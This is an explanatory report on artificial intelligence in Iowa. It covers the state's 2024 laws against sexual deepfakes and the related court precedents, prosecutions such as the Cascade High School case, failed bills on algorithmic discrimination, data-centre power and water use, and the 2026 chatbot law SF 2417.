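# Artificial intelligence in Iowa: deepfake laws, data centres and federal preemption

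## Iowa's legislature, its AI laws in outline and how data centres work

Iowa is a farming state of about 3.2 million people in the American Midwest. Artificial intelligence (AI) has come before its government in two largely separate ways. The legislature has passed a law on chatbots and criminal laws against sexual deepfakes (images, video or recordings that software has altered or generated to falsely show a real person). Microsoft, Meta and Google have built very large computing sites in the state, including the one where OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4. City councils, county boards and utilities make most of the decisions about these data centres, but the legislature controls their state tax breaks.

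### The state government and the 2026 election

Iowa's legislature, the General Assembly, has 50 senators and 100 representatives. Its session starts on the second Monday in January and lasts about 110 days in odd-numbered years and 100 in even-numbered ones. Republicans have controlled both chambers and the governor's office since 2017, and Kim Reynolds has been governor for nearly all of that time. Brenna Bird, also a Republican, became attorney general in January 2023. The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, is responsible for enforcing the chatbot law.

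Voters ended full Republican control on 3 November 2026. Rob Sand, the Democratic state auditor, beat the Republican Zach Lahn for governor by 55.4 to 44.5 percent, according to the unofficial results in Belin's *First take on Iowa's 2026 election results* (2026). Sand takes office in January 2027. The Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, also lost, by a much smaller margin, and conceded to the Democrat Nate Willems, as NewsRadio 600 WMT reported in *Republican Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird concedes race to Democrat Nate Willems* (2026).

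Republicans kept both chambers of Iowa's legislature, according to the Times Republican's *Iowa House speaker says no special session before new governor takes office* (2026). Their House majority shrinks from 67–33 to 56–44, according to Belin's *Iowa House, Senate Republicans stick with current leaders* (2026). Two days earlier, Barton's *Democrats flip 10 Iowa House seats, narrowing GOP control* (2026) put the Democratic gain at ten seats, which would leave Republicans with 57. Republicans entered the election with 32 Senate seats to the Democrats' 17, with one vacant, and early results in the Cherokee Chronicle Times' *Iowa Republicans' legislative majorities shrink in 2026 elections* (2026) showed them taking a seat from a sitting Democrat.

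Overriding a governor's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In the House that means 67 votes, the number Republicans had. From January they will be eleven short and will need Democratic help to override Sand's veto. Sand will need Republican votes to pass any bill, including the restrictions on data centres listed among the new administration's priorities in Sand's first interview after the election. The Times Republican covered the interview in *Gov.-elect Rob Sand emphasizes need for Iowa government to work together* (2026).

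The interviewers also asked Sand about a special session, in which the outgoing legislature could reduce the governor's powers before the handover. "Don't do that," he said. Pat Grassley, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the same day that he did not expect a special session.

### How a bill becomes law

Bills that start in the House have the prefix HF, for House File, and those that start in the Senate have SF, for Senate File. In even-numbered years, bill numbers start above 2000, so SF 2417 must come from an even-numbered year.

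HSB stands for House Study Bill (the Senate's version is SSB). According to the Legislative Services Agency's *The General Assembly* (2022), a study bill is a draft that a committee uses to gauge how an idea will be received, and the governor, state agencies and committee chairs can all have one written. If the committee approves the draft, it introduces the bill under the committee's name and the bill gets a regular number. For example, the Iowa House's *House Calendar* (2026) for 20 March lists HF 2185, a bill on health savings accounts, as "Formerly HSB 518". A study bill that the committee does not approve keeps its HSB number and does not itself reach the floor.

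When a bill reaches a committee, the chair appoints a subcommittee to review it in detail. The subcommittee reports back and the full committee votes. If the committee approves the bill, it goes on the calendar of bills eligible for debate. The majority leader chooses which of these bills to call up, so a bill on the calendar may never be debated. To pass, a bill needs 51 votes in the House or 26 in the Senate, which is a majority of all seats rather than of the members present. The other chamber then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill returns to the first chamber. If the two chambers cannot agree, ten members from both chambers and both parties try to write a compromise.

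Bills in Iowa's legislature face two deadlines, each known as a "funnel". The joint rules for 2025 and 2026, set out in the Iowa House's *House Concurrent Resolution No. 5*, put the first funnel at the end of the eighth week of the 2025 session and the sixth week of the 2026 session. A committee in the bill's own chamber must approve it by then, and a committee in the other chamber must approve it by the second funnel, four weeks later. In 2026 the two dates were 20 February and 20 March, according to the League of Women Voters of Iowa's *Session Timeline* (2026).

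Bills on taxes, spending and government oversight are exempt from the funnel deadlines, as are some bills that the chambers' leaders sponsor. Leaders can also place a bill on the "unfinished business" calendar, which keeps it eligible for the rest of the session. They did this with many prominent bills in 2025. Grassley explained that leaders did not want priorities to die merely because they needed more work, according to *What's still moving—and what's not—after Iowa legislature's second funnel* (Opsahl, 2025). A legislator can also take the wording of a bill that missed the deadline and offer it as an amendment to one that survived. So even if an Iowa bill "died in the funnel", its proposals may still return in another bill.

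A bill that stalls in the first year of a General Assembly is still pending in the second, although either chamber's rules may send it back to committee. It does not carry over into the next General Assembly. A new General Assembly replaces the 2025–2026 one in January 2027, so anyone who wants to revive an AI bill that failed in those years will have to reintroduce it.

A bill goes last to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or do nothing. While the legislature is sitting, a bill the governor does not act on becomes law after three days. If a bill arrives in the final three days of the session or later, the governor has 30 days to sign or veto it, and it fails if the governor does neither. This is called a pocket veto. Most new laws take effect on 1 July.

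### The AI laws in outline

- 2024: Iowa makes sexual deepfakes a crime through two laws, SF 2243 and HF 2240.
- 2025: Legislators consider HSB 294, on discrimination by AI systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, and do not pass it.
- 2026: The legislature passes SF 2417, on chatbots, which Iowa law calls "conversational AI services".

In June 2026 the legislature's nonpartisan lawyers published a short survey for legislators, the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026). It calls SF 2417 the General Assembly's "first law that directly addresses AI". The word "directly" distinguishes SF 2417 from the 2024 deepfake laws, whose text never mentions AI. Those laws forbid certain kinds of image, whatever software produced them, and AI image generators fall under them only because they are a very easy way to make such images.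 SF 2417, by contrast, gives a company duties because it operates an AI. A writer can defensibly date Iowa's first AI law to either 2024 or 2026, as long as it is clear which sense is meant.

The lawyers' survey is brief and incomplete, and it leaves out the 2024 laws. It mentions that state legislatures, including Iowa's, have considered bills on subjects such as deepfakes, but it discusses deepfake laws only in the part on other states, mostly in connection with elections. It names two Iowa bills from 2026 that did not pass: SF 2199, on who owns an AI system's output and the trained system itself, and HSB 766, on AI in the practice of medicine. It does not mention HSB 294, although it notes that nine state legislatures have passed bills against the kind of discrimination that bill dealt with.

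All state laws are subject to federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The principle comes from Article VI of the US Constitution, which ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts also find preemption without such a clause when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room, when it is impossible to obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress gave it.

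All these routes require a valid federal law. A bill that has passed only one house of Congress does not qualify. In an executive order, the president can instruct federal lawyers to sue a state, or agencies to look for grants they may lawfully withhold, and that may be enough to make legislators nervous. But the order cannot cancel a state law unless it draws on a power that a statute or the Constitution gives the president. Without such a power, Iowa's attorney general can keep enforcing SF 2417 until a court or Congress intervenes.

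### What a data centre does with electricity and water

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use over a network. A hyperscale data centre is a very large one, run by or for a company such as Microsoft, Meta or Google. The servers stand in long rows of racks. Those meant for AI contain graphics processors or similar chips, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. To train a model, engineers run thousands of these chips together for weeks or months while the software adjusts billions of numerical settings. Answering one question afterwards takes a tiny fraction of that computing, but users send questions continuously.

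The chips need power around the clock, and the largest sites draw hundreds of megawatts. A site drawing a steady 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat inside the building. Chips slow down or fail when they get too hot, so the operator has to move the heat outdoors as fast as the servers produce it. How much water the site needs depends largely on the cooling method.

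Outside-air cooling is the simplest method. Fans pull outdoor air through filters and push it along the fronts of the racks. The air passes through the servers, picks up their heat and leaves through vents at the back or in the roof. In winter the operator mixes some of the warm exhaust back in to keep the intake from getting too cold. The method uses hardly any water and only enough electricity to turn the fans, but it stops working well when the outdoor air is much above 27 °C (about 80 °F) or is too damp or dusty.

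Some data centres switch to evaporative cooling on hot days, and others use it most of the year. In direct systems, fans draw incoming air through wet pads, where evaporating water cools and moistens the air before it reaches the servers. Larger systems often use a cooling tower instead. Water in pipes collects heat from the building and passes it to a second stream of water, which trickles down through the tower while fans blow air across it. Part of that stream evaporates, which cools the rest so that it can be used again. Both methods work less well in humid weather, including Iowa's summers, because moist air can take up less water vapour.

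Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing one megawatt-hour of heat takes about 1,500 litres (390 gallons). A 100-megawatt data centre that shed all its heat this way for a full day would evaporate about 3.6 million litres, or over 900,000 gallons. Sites that switch to outside air in cool weather use far less water over a year, but their demand is concentrated on the hottest days, when the town's other customers also want water. An annual total can hide these peaks.

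A data centre's water withdrawal is everything it takes from a river, an aquifer or the city mains, and its water consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it has evaporated. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the water circulating in a cooling tower gets saltier, and the operator must drain some off, usually to the sewer, and replace it with fresh water. The drained water counts as withdrawn but not consumed. If the operator drains it when the minerals are four times as concentrated as in the supply, three of every four litres withdrawn evaporate and one is drained. A company and its critics can therefore quote quite different figures for the same site, both correct, if one is using withdrawal and the other consumption.

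In closed-loop cooling, the operator fills a sealed circuit of pipes once, with water or a water-based coolant. Pumps send the liquid to metal plates on the chips, or to coils near the racks, where it absorbs heat. It then flows through a heat exchanger, which removes the heat, and returns to the chips or racks. The loop itself consumes almost no water, but closed-loop sites differ in where the heat goes after the exchanger. Some use dry coolers, which are in effect big radiators with fans, or refrigeration machines that release the heat to the air. These sites save water but usually use more electricity. Others use an open cooling tower, which evaporates water, so a site described as closed-loop can still consume water.

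### Why the companies came to Iowa

Iowa has "more than 100 data centers", according to the Hubbell Environmental Law Initiative's *Data Centers 101*, a guide that the University of Iowa's law school published in November 2026. That total is not a count of hyperscale sites. Some of the centres have run for nearly two decades with little controversy, and the guide attributes the recent controversy to the size of the new ones. The legislature's lawyers name Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple among the owners.

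Electricity is a large part of Iowa's appeal to data centre companies. Prices have been low by national standards, and wind turbines generate more than half of the power produced in the state, which helps companies that have promised their investors clean energy. But the servers draw from the same grid as everyone else, so on still evenings they rely on gas and coal.

The other reasons are mostly geographic. Large parcels of flat land near transmission lines are easier to find around Des Moines or Council Bluffs than near a coastal city. Long winters allow outside-air cooling for much of the year. Fibre-optic cables between the coasts cross the state, so data can travel quickly in both directions. Other Midwestern states can offer much of this, so Iowa also competes on taxes. It exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on much of what they buy, a break that Sand wants to end.

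## The 2024 laws against sexual deepfakes

Before 2024, Iowa already punished people for possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and for spreading someone's nude photos without consent. But legislators wrote those laws for camera images. The possession law covered images of a minor "engaging" in a sexual act, and the harassment law, since reworded, covered "a photograph or film". Someone who used software to put a classmate's face on another person's nude body could argue that the classmate had not engaged in anything and that the result was not a photograph of her.

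The legislature amended the first law with SF 2243 and the second with HF 2240. SF 2243 passed the Senate 46–0 and the House 93–0, according to LegiScan's *IA SF2243* (2024). Governor Kim Reynolds signed SF 2243 on 10 April 2024 and HF 2240 on 19 April. SF 2243 took effect on 1 July.

### SF 2243: possessing an altered image of a minor

Section 728.12 of the Iowa Code, on "sexual exploitation of a minor", contains three offences. The enrolled bill, the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2243* (2024), changed only one of them, the ban on knowingly buying or possessing a visual depiction of a minor engaged in a prohibited sexual act. It widened that ban to images "created, adapted, or modified" to make an identifiable minor appear to be engaged in such an act.

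An identifiable minor is a real person whom others could recognize by face, likeness or other distinguishing features. The person must have been under 18 either when the image was made or in the picture used to make it, so the law also protects an adult whose childhood photo is altered. Prosecutors must show that the image depicts a real, recognizable person, but they do not have to prove who that person is.

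The Iowa Legislature's *Obscenity*, the code chapter that contains section 728.12, lists the prohibited acts. The list is broader than the phrase "prohibited acts" suggests, because it includes a minor's nudity where the purpose is to arouse or satisfy a viewer's sexual desires. It therefore covers the output of "nudify" apps, which remove the clothes from people in photos, although a defendant could argue that the purpose was mockery.

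A first offence is a class D felony, with up to five years in prison and a fine of $1,025 to $10,245. Any later offence is a class C felony, with up to ten years.

SF 2243's wider definition applies only to buying and possessing images, although the bill's title refers to their "creation". The other two offences in section 728.12 carry heavier penalties but are still written as if a real child were in front of a camera. Causing a minor to engage in a sexual act that someone may record is a class B felony, and promoting material that shows a "live performance" by a minor is a class C felony. "Promote" includes manufacturing, sending and publishing. On a plain reading, neither offence covers a deepfake, because someone who alters a yearbook photo has not caused the minor to do anything, and the result does not obviously show a live performance. Anyone who makes an image normally possesses it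 too, so the maker faces the same felony charge as a friend who saves a copy.

The legislature has since made sentences under section 728.12 harsher. SF 2243 had kept an older rule that counted several images of the same minor as one offence. A 2025 amendment reversed that rule. Under the current text, the Iowa Legislature's *Sexual exploitation of a minor*, each image is a separate offence, so fifty altered images of one classmate now count as fifty felonies instead of one.

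Reynolds then approved HF 2515 on 9 April 2026. It rules out deferred and suspended sentences for every offence in the section, according to the Iowa Legislature's *Sexual Exploitation of a Minor* (2026). A deferred sentence lets a judge put off sentencing while the defendant serves probation, and a suspended sentence replaces the prison term with probation. An 18-year-old convicted in adult court of possessing a single altered picture can no longer avoid prison in either way. Neither change distinguishes altered images from recordings of actual abuse.

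### HF 2240: sharing an altered image of anyone

HF 2240 restricts the sharing of sexual deepfakes of adults as well as minors. The enrolled text of the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2240* (2024) replaced "photograph or film" in the harassment law with "visual depiction", a term that includes any digital image. It also extended the law to cover any recognizable person whose image is used to create a false nude or sexual picture.

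Sharing such a picture without the person's consent is harassment in the first degree, an aggravated misdemeanor punishable by up to two years' confinement and a fine of $855 to $8,540. An adult offender must also register as a sex offender. Previously, registration required a finding that the harassment was sexually motivated. Juveniles do not have to register for this offence.

The person depicted must have consented to the sharing of the image. Agreeing to pose for a picture, or to let a partner make one with software, is not enough. Prosecutors used to have to prove that the accused knew the other person had not consented, but HF 2240 removed that requirement by deleting the words "knowing that".

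The intent requirement is a bigger obstacle, because the current statute, the Iowa Legislature's *Harassment*, applies only to someone who acts "with intent to intimidate, annoy, or alarm another person". That easily covers a man who posts a fake nude of a former partner to hurt her, but a man who trades fake nudes of a co-worker in a private chat group, hoping she never finds out, could argue that he had no such intent. The statute also exempts disclosures in the public interest, such as news reporting, and online services that carry what other people post.

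### Three cases

Take someone who makes a nude image with an AI tool, keeps it on a phone and sends it to friends.

If a sexual deepfake shows a 16-year-old classmate, both laws can apply. Keeping the image is a class D felony if its purpose is sexual, and a friend who knowingly saves it commits the same offence. Sending it is first-degree harassment if the sender meant to intimidate, annoy or alarm. Evidence that the sender wanted to humiliate the classmate strengthens the harassment charge but may weaken the felony charge.

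If a sexual deepfake shows a 30-year-old co-worker, SF 2243 applies only if the maker started from a childhood photo. Without such a photo, neither law forbids making or keeping the image. Sending it without the co-worker's consent is first-degree harassment, but only if the sender has the required intent.

Neither law covers a fully synthetic image of a child, because both require a recognizable real person. This is true even if the developer trained the AI on photographs of real children, since none of them is recognizable in the result. Iowa's older obscenity offences cover a few situations. Adults may not give obscene material to minors (a parent or guardian is exempt), and since 2025 minors may not distribute it to each other. Nobody may sell or rent hard-core pornography that meets the legal test for obscenity. But an adult who makes such images, collects them and shares them with other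 adults for free breaks none of these laws.

The two statutes also do not cover non-sexual deepfakes. A separate 2024 bill on election deepfakes failed, and legislators returned to the subject in 2025 with HSB 294.

### Why fully synthetic images are hard to ban

Iowa's legislators cannot simply delete the requirement of a real child, because the US Supreme Court has ruled out that kind of ban. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the relevant cases in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* in August 2026.

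The First Amendment protects most sexual images, but not obscenity or CSAM. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban CSAM even when it is not obscene, because producers exploit real children to make it and its circulation adds to the harm.

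In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that *Ferber* was based on the harm to children in production, and that a computer-generated image that depicts no real child involves no such harm. Congress also had not limited the ban to obscene images.

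The government had offered four other justifications, and the Court rejected them all:

- Abusers could use the images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because it might reach a child.
- The images could encourage paedophiles to commit abuse. The Court saw only a remote connection.
- They would sustain the market for real CSAM. The Court found this implausible, since producers who could sell a legal substitute would have little reason to risk prison.
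- They would make it hard to prove that other images were real. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

*Ashcroft* did not decide the status of "morphed" pictures, in which someone alters an image of a real child, so SF 2243 is easier to defend under the First Amendment. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Iowa, upheld a federal ban on morphed images in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), in which a man had distributed a sexual image with his eleven-year-old half-sister's face superimposed on a woman's. The court found a compelling interest in protecting the child and no less restrictive way to do it, according to Justia. The Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits go further and give morphed images no First Amendment protection, according to the law review article *No Child Was Harmed in the Making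 of This Video*.

Obscenity law is the remaining option for banning sexual images of children who do not exist. Congress used it in the 2003 PROTECT Act, which bans obscene images of minors whether or not the minor exists. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it refused to extend that protection to CSAM showing real children.

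In *Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit had to choose between those two precedents. Prosecutors alleged that Steven Anderegg had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children and had sent some to a minor, but they conceded that the images showed no actual child. The court followed *Stanley* and upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, while the charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remained. The judges had misgivings because such images have become so realistic, but they considered themselves bound by precedent. Two of the three asked the Supreme Court for guidance. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) addressed that request in November.

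The Seventh Circuit covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, so *Anderegg* does not bind courts in Iowa. The Eighth Circuit has been more receptive to prosecutors. According to Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, it rejected a challenge from a man a jury had convicted of receiving obscene anime images, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children are real or fictional. But that case was about receiving images and left open whether someone may keep them at home. In a state prosecution, Iowa's courts would have to decide that question, and the only First Amendment rulings that bind them are the US Supreme Court's.

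### HF 826, the attempt to close the gap

The Iowa Legislature's *House File 826* would make it a crime to produce, distribute or receive obscene images of minors, or to possess them with intent to distribute. It applies the three-part *Miller* test for obscenity and does not require "that the minor depicted actually exists". A first offence would be an aggravated misdemeanor, later offences would be class D felonies, and offenders would have to register.

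The bill mostly avoids the problem in *Anderegg* because the words "intent to distribute" mean it would not punish someone for merely having a synthetic image at home. It would still punish someone for making one there, even for private use, and the Seventh Circuit did not rule on whether *Stanley* protects that. HF 826 would therefore close most of the gap, but a person who only collected such images would still avoid liability unless prosecutors could prove how the images were made or received.

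The bill passed the House 96–0 on 26 March 2025 and then stayed in a Senate subcommittee for almost a year, according to FastDemocracy's *HF 826*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 March 2026, two days before the second funnel deadline. It went onto the unfinished-business calendar on 26 March, but the Senate never voted on it. In the same session, both chambers unanimously passed the chatbot law, which includes safeguards against sexually explicit exchanges with minors.

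In the Iowa Legislature's *House File 826 S-5106*, the Senate committee had proposed an exemption for people who try in good faith to detect or report the material, provided they work with the police, a court or a recognized reporting system. The exemption would help content moderators but do little for an AI company that wanted to test whether its own model could produce such images, because it does not cover producing them beyond what reporting or evidence strictly requires.

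In June 2026 prosecutors and sheriffs asked legislators to try again. Andrew Ritland, the Mahaska County attorney, who helped draft HF 826, said Iowa now depends on federal authorities, who tend to focus on larger, multistate investigations. He also said investigators can no longer reliably tell synthetic images from real ones, and that offenders use fakes to extort real images from children. Joe Kennedy, the Dubuque County sheriff, wanted stronger penalties and clearer definitions.

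In a handout for legislators, Ritland argued that synthetic images inspire abuse, help offenders groom children, support the market for real CSAM and complicate prosecutions. The Supreme Court rejected almost exactly these four arguments in *Ashcroft*. They may still be good reasons for a legislator to vote for HF 826, and the fourth is much stronger than it was in 2002. In court, however, whether the bill survived would depend on its obscenity test.

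No representative voted against HF 826, but laws of this type face a civil-liberties objection. In March 2026 the lawyers for Eddie Seaton, the defendant in the anime case, asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) questioned whether the First Amendment allows the federal statute to cover hand-drawn cartoons that depict no real child. HF 826 is just as broad. It applies to "any visual depiction", so a drawing would be criminal if a jury found it obscene, whether or not AI was used to make it.

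The bill expires with the current General Assembly, and Ritland plans to seek its reintroduction in 2027.

### The Cascade case

On 25 March 2025, almost nine months after SF 2243 took effect, officials at Cascade High School in north-eastern Iowa learned of fake nude images of their students. A group of students had allegedly taken girls' photos from social media and put the girls' faces on nude bodies, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Northeast Iowa school district investigates AI-generated nude images of students* (2025). There were 44 victims, and prosecutors charged four boys as juveniles, according to *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), an article from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

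Prosecutors charged three of the boys under state law with the three offences in section 728.12 and first-degree harassment, with one count of each for each victim, according to KDST's *AI Photo Case Involving Cascade High School Students Adjudicated in Juvenile Court*. Each boy faced 196 counts, which implies 49 victims rather than 44. The charges included the class B felony of causing a minor to engage in a sexual act and the class C felony of promoting a recorded performance, although SF 2243 did not extend either offence to altered images.

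The juvenile court has since tried the case, but its findings are confidential. The county attorney, Scott Nelson, said only that the victims and their parents knew the outcome. The public therefore does not know whether the court accepted the more serious charges, and other Iowa prosecutors have no published ruling to rely on.

The victims and their parents were angry at the school as well as at the boys. The girls said in a joint statement that the school had warned them not to talk about the images and that nobody checked on them the next day. Several had to sit beside the boys in class. Konieczny reported in *Parents, students confront school board after AI generated nude photos circulate* that parents at a school board meeting on 28 April disputed the superintendent's assurance that counselling had been available. The school's only full-time counsellor was a man.

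The Western Dubuque Community School District replied that it had alerted law enforcement immediately, that most of the conduct took place off school grounds and that federal privacy law prevented it from discussing discipline. The Cascade police gave a different account of how quickly it did so, describing communication from the school as "averted or slow coming" in a statement to the board meeting. By September the district was barring any student charged with making or distributing the images from attending the school in person, according to WGLR's *Three charged following nude AI images in Cascade* (2025).

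Bringing charges took about six months. Investigators needed subpoenas and search warrants to get data from technology companies, and Kennedy said that AI companies abroad can refuse American subpoenas. The sheriff's office later helped develop a presentation to teach students to report nude images of minors rather than forward them. Under section 728.12, a student who knowingly keeps such an image can commit a felony even if someone else made it.

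### The Erselius case and federal law

Federal prosecutors brought the case against Jack Erselius, a 20-year-old from Montezuma who used AI to remove the clothes from pictures of real girls. He had made or obtained computer-generated images of 13 victims under 18. He also sent the victims' locations and satellite views of their homes to people he was soliciting online to stalk and rape them. On 8 July 2026 a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for receiving child pornography and for 11 counts of cyberstalking (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison*, 2026). Because the sentence also covers the cyberstalking, it is a poor guide to what an Iowan might get for the images alone. Prosecutors did not need SF 2243, because federal law has covered morphed images of real children since 1996.

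A newer federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. President Trump signed it in May 2025, two months after the Cascade images came to light, so prosecutors could not have used it against the boys. The first person convicted under it was James Strahler of Ohio, according to the Meigs Independent Press' *Columbus man sentenced to 15 years for cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

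The Act requires online platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. This may be the more useful part of the Act for victims in Iowa, because the state's 2024 laws punish the person who keeps or shares a picture but give the victim no way to make a website take it down.

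## Rules for agencies and AI companies, and the federal attempts to override them

The 2024 deepfake laws punish people for what they do with images. Iowa's rules for organizations that use or sell AI began with state agencies.

### The state's policy on its own use of AI

Iowa's policy on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video, took effect on 31 March 2025. The State of Iowa's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) binds the employees and contractors of "Supported Entities". It does not define the term, but these are presumably agencies that get their technology services from the Department of Management. The policy is only recommended practice for other agencies. A PDF version, the Iowa Department of Management's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), labels the policy "interim" and schedules a review for March 2026.

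Employees may use AI for most office work, including drafting contracts, writing code and making decisions. But they need the department's written approval to use a free tool, or to put protected data or internal communications into any AI system. The same restriction applies to automated note-takers in meetings. Employees may not use personal accounts for work.

An employee must review everything the AI produces, and may not use it verbatim or as the sole basis for a final business decision. Read literally, the ban on verbatim use means an employee who asks a chatbot for a routine letter has to change it before sending it. Members of the public using a state chatbot must always be able to switch to a human.

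The department also approves AI training courses, but agency leaders set their own procedures for complying. The policy does not provide for audits, penalties or a public list of the tools in use. It also excludes "traditional data science", so it probably does not cover an older statistical model that ranks applicants for a benefit.

The Iowa General Assembly's *Senate Study Bill 3014* (2026) would have required the Department of Management to publish an inventory of state agencies' AI systems. It would also have barred agencies from using AI in ways that caused state workers to lose jobs or pay, and from transferring employees' existing duties to AI at all. Only unions representing state employees registered in favour, according to Iowa Capital Dispatch's *How is AI being used by state employees in Iowa?* (2026). Senator Liz Bennett, a Democrat, supported the bill because AI can make faulty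 inferences that lead to someone losing a job.

Andrew Ritland, the county attorney who helped draft HF 826, called the ban on transferring duties "short sighted" because compiling data by machine could save taxpayers money. The ban was broad enough to cover even tasks that agency staff disliked. The sponsor, Republican Senator Charlie McClintock, promised changes, and a subcommittee advanced the bill in January, but it did not become law.

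### HSB 294: discrimination by high-risk AI

The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 294*, which Representative Ray Sorensen proposed as a committee chairman in March 2025, would have regulated private companies' use of AI. It covered any "high-risk" system that makes a "consequential decision" or is "a factor that would likely alter the outcome" of one. These are decisions with a significant effect on whether someone gets:

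- a pardon, parole, probation or release
- education or employment
- a loan or other financial service
- an essential government service
- health care, insurance or a legal service

Housing is not on the list, so software that screens tenants would not count, although two of the bill's exemptions make exceptions for housing decisions. The drafters may have left housing out by mistake.

The bill also exempted systems intended only for a "preparatory task", and any technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language if it is subject to a policy against unlawful content. Most commercial chatbots have such a policy, so an employer who pasted fifty résumés into a chatbot and asked for the best five could argue that the bill did not apply.

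Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined such discrimination as unfavourable treatment "due to" characteristics such as age, race, sex, religion or disability. It did not settle whether this covers a system that is not given an applicant's race but relies on postcodes closely correlated with race.

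Suppose an Iowa lender buys a credit-scoring system and rejects most applicants who score badly. The software company, as the developer, would have to give the lender summaries of the training data, the system's known limitations, the results of its tests for discrimination and instructions for monitoring, though it could withhold trade secrets. It would also have to describe on its website how it manages the risks.

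The lender, as the deployer, would need a risk management programme and a written impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. The assessment would be due within 90 days after the system became available, so the lender could use the scores before finishing it. After that, the lender would have to check the system for discrimination at least once a year.

Suppose one of those checks shows that the system marks down applicants over 60. If the lender gave the developer a credible report of discrimination, the developer would have 90 days to tell the attorney general. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and would first have to send a notice of violation and allow 90 days to fix the problem. A company that did not fix it could face a civil penalty of up to $40,000 per violation.

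A company that had met all the documentation requirements would have a "rebuttable presumption" in court that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general could overcome by proving otherwise. This would give companies a strong reason to complete the paperwork, but completing it would not guarantee that their systems were fair.

The bill would do little for the rejected applicants. It required deployers to tell people when they were interacting with AI, but someone whose application was scored in the background might never interact with it. The bill gave applicants no right to an explanation or an appeal, and no right to sue under it. They could still sue under existing discrimination law, where the presumption would not protect the lender.

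Under a separate part of HSB 294, published AI-generated material that expressly urged people to vote for or against a candidate or ballot measure would have had to include the words "this material was generated using artificial intelligence". Wilfully leaving them out would have been a serious misdemeanor, with up to a year's confinement. The rule was poorly suited to deepfakes because it would have covered a harmless leaflet written by a chatbot, but not a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe if the video never mentioned voting.

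A three-member subcommittee and then the full committee approved the bill on 6 March 2025, two days after its introduction, according to LegiPlex's *Iowa House Bill HSB294* (2025). The full committee's 18–3 vote is the last action listed in BillTrack50's *IA HSB294* (2025). No version of the bill became law.

### HF 406: letting individuals sue

Representative Aime Wichtendahl, a Democrat, took a different approach in the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 406*, introduced three weeks before HSB 294. The bill required companies to ask before AI on a phone or computer used someone's private data, and to let users remove AI that came with the device. It did not deal with discrimination, so it would not have helped the rejected borrowers.

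HF 406 would also have banned realistic AI copies of a person's voice or appearance made without consent for certain purposes, including advertising, embarrassing the person and supporting a political campaign that the person does not support. This would have covered many of the non-sexual deepfakes that the 2024 laws leave out.

Anyone could sue over a violation, alone or in a class action, for actual damages and up to $250,000 in punitive damages. Each device counted as a separate violation, so an app that misused data on 10,000 Iowa phones could in theory have cost its developer $2.5 billion in punitive damages. But courts would have had to consider the company's good faith and the economic effect.

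A subcommittee recommended the bill on 5 March 2025, two days before the first funnel deadline, and Open States' *HF 406* (2025) lists no later action. In January 2026 Henry Stone, a Republican, introduced HF 2082, a bill with the same title. LegiList's *HF 2082* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

### SF 2417, the chatbot law

The chatbot law passed much more easily. It got 48 votes in the Senate on 24 February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SF 2417* (2026), and nobody in either chamber voted against it. Reynolds signed it, according to the Office of the Governor of Iowa's *Governor Kim Reynolds signed the following bills into law* (2026). The law applies from 1 July 2027.

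The Iowa General Assembly's Senate File 2417 covers publicly available AI whose "primary purpose" is to simulate human conversation. It exempts customer-service bots, voice assistants on consumer devices, services limited to a narrow topic and tools that businesses use internally. Journalists assume that it covers ChatGPT and Claude, but their makers could argue that the chatbots' primary purpose is to get work done.

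Another exemption covers "a feature within another software application" that does not have conversation as its primary purpose. If that condition applies to the application rather than the feature, a chatbot inside a social network could be exempt even if it only chats.

The operator, the company that develops the service and offers it to the public, owes three duties to users of any age:

- If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must display a permanent notice that it is AI, or repeat the notice every three hours.
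- It must have a protocol for messages about suicide or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service.
- It must not knowingly and intentionally make the chatbot present itself as a provider of professional mental health care.

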